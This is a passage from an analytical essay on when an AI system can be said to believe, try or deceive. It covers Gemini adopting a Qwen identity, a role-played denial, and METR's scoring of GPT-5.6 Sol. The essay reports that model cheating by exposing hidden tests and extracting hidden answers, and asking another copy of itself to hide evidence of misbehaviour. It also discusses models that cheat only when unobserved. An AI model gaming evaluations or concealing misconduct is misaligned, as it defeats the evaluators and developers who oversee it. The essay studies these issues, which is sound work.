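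The natural remedy is to change one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation looks better. The owner's scepticism plays the same role in this test as the shelf in the warehouse.

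With language models, a change in the scenario may change more than the observer intended. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even when they questioned it. They suggest that the instructions had changed what it believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. It might only have been following its instructions very faithfully, but they note that it didn't hold on to the identity in the same way when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. This is some evidence for a change of belief, although a model that was only following instructions might also treat "you are Qwen" and "pretend you are Qwen" as different orders.

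In a different test, Gemini was told that it was a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and that there had been a breach. When the president asked about the breach, the model denied everything, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped characters of this kind. It seems to have been writing a scene, so its denial shouldn't be counted as a lie.

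Some uncertainty about beliefs is harmless. If a man tells a colleague that he has left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom. Either way, the colleague can predict that the man will have to ask someone to let him in. The uncertainty about Gemini is more serious because the explanations lead to different predictions about what it will say when the president's questions are real.

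Smith and colleagues also point out that a model in an ordinary conversation only produces words, so there are no actions to compare with what it says. When a coding model claims to have left a file alone and then edits it, an observer can compare the edit with the claim. But they warn that behaviour in realistic tasks has more possible explanations, which makes deception hard to identify there too. Trying may be easier to identify than deceiving, because one can show that the model was trying to change the file without showing what it wanted anybody to believe.

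### Conditions nobody has observed

Even an attribution that has passed many tests may fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) proposed that researchers ask how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system instead of whether the system is an agent. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is not enough for arguments about the dangers of AI, which depend on predicting that a system will do something it has never done before. Its behaviour so far may fit a goal, but that doesn't explain why it should continue to do so in completely new circumstances.

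The objection applies to harmless robots too. Suppose the charging station in the warehouse has always stood under a lamp. "It is trying to reach the station" and "it is trying to reach the lamp" then predict the same moves, including the same detours round shelves, so watching the robot for longer gives the engineers no evidence for one over the other. If the owner moves the station to another building and leaves the lamp behind, the two attributions predict different moves, and only one prediction will come true.

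MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system actually meets. They add that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that an observer might intervene, as the engineers could by moving the lamp, to distinguish a system's true goal from one that merely correlates with it.

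jbkjr replied to Shah that we can require an attribution to predict behaviour in new conditions as well. To have any confidence that it will, we need further assumptions about how the system works or how its training shaped it. Shah agreed. An engineer who finds that the robot steers by a sensor for bright light has a good reason to expect it to stay with the lamp.

She can use this finding without deciding whether the sensor's signal is a belief, but she should not rely on an attribution in a new situation just because it was useful in the old ones. Smolin and Wilder's tests on unfamiliar domains give some reason for confidence about the most capable models, though all three domains involved answering questions about a written description. Sometimes the engineers can test an attribution in a new situation by moving the lamp. It is much harder to stage a situation in which a powerful system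 could do serious damage, and nobody would want to test the attribution by letting the damage happen.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often broke the rules. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail it after five minutes.

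METR gives a model many software tasks, records which ones it completes, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

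How METR treats these runs makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

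The way cheating is scored can change the estimate of what a model can do. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people about twenty hours. It completes four and fails three without cheating, and passes the other three by cheating. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 40%, so its 50% horizon is probably shorter than twenty hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is probably longer. If they are left out, the rate is four in seven, or 57%.

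The real estimate is especially sensitive because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its new set would take people eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

How best to treat cheating runs depends on what someone wants to predict. A company that needs honest repairs to its software can't use a program that passes by exposing the tests, so it has good reason to count cheating as failure. But a cheating run doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs won't show what the model could do if the loopholes were closed, either. If it cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise do, leaving out those runs will make it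 look more capable than it is.

METR calls these runs "cheating attempts", but it can score them without knowing whether the model intended anything. It needs to know how the model got its result and whether the task allowed that method. If a fault in the test had marked every answer as correct, METR would also have had to discard the result, but nobody would have called the fault an attempt.

To say that the model was trying to find out about the hidden tests, we need evidence that its behaviour was directed at that goal. The code in its submissions is fairly strong evidence, because code that reveals hidden tests is unlikely to be a by-product of an honest solution. A model that opened every file in a folder and happened to find the answer would be a much weaker case. As with the robot, the best test would be for METR to block the model's first route to the hidden tests and see whether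 it looked for a second. If it did, the word "attempt" would be justified. METR's post describes no such experiment, and its scoring didn't require one.

Whether it was an attempt to *cheat* also depends, as with the rewritten tests, on whether the model had the information that its method was against the rules. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If a clearer rule makes cheating rarer, Smith and colleagues' two unknowns arise again, because the model may have lacked information that the rule supplied, or it may have had the information already and changed its aim because the instruction was more forceful.

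Concealment is better evidence that a model has this information, since there is usually little point in hiding something permitted. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model attempted to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This isn't conclusive, because a model could have learned to hide certain things as the dog learned to whine. But that explanation would be hard to defend if the model hid only what its instructions forbade, and stopped hiding it when they allowed it.

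METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would see no cheating from either a model that doesn't cheat or one that cheats only when nobody will notice, just as both hypotheses about the robot predicted fifty moves east. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't tell these two cases apart, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.
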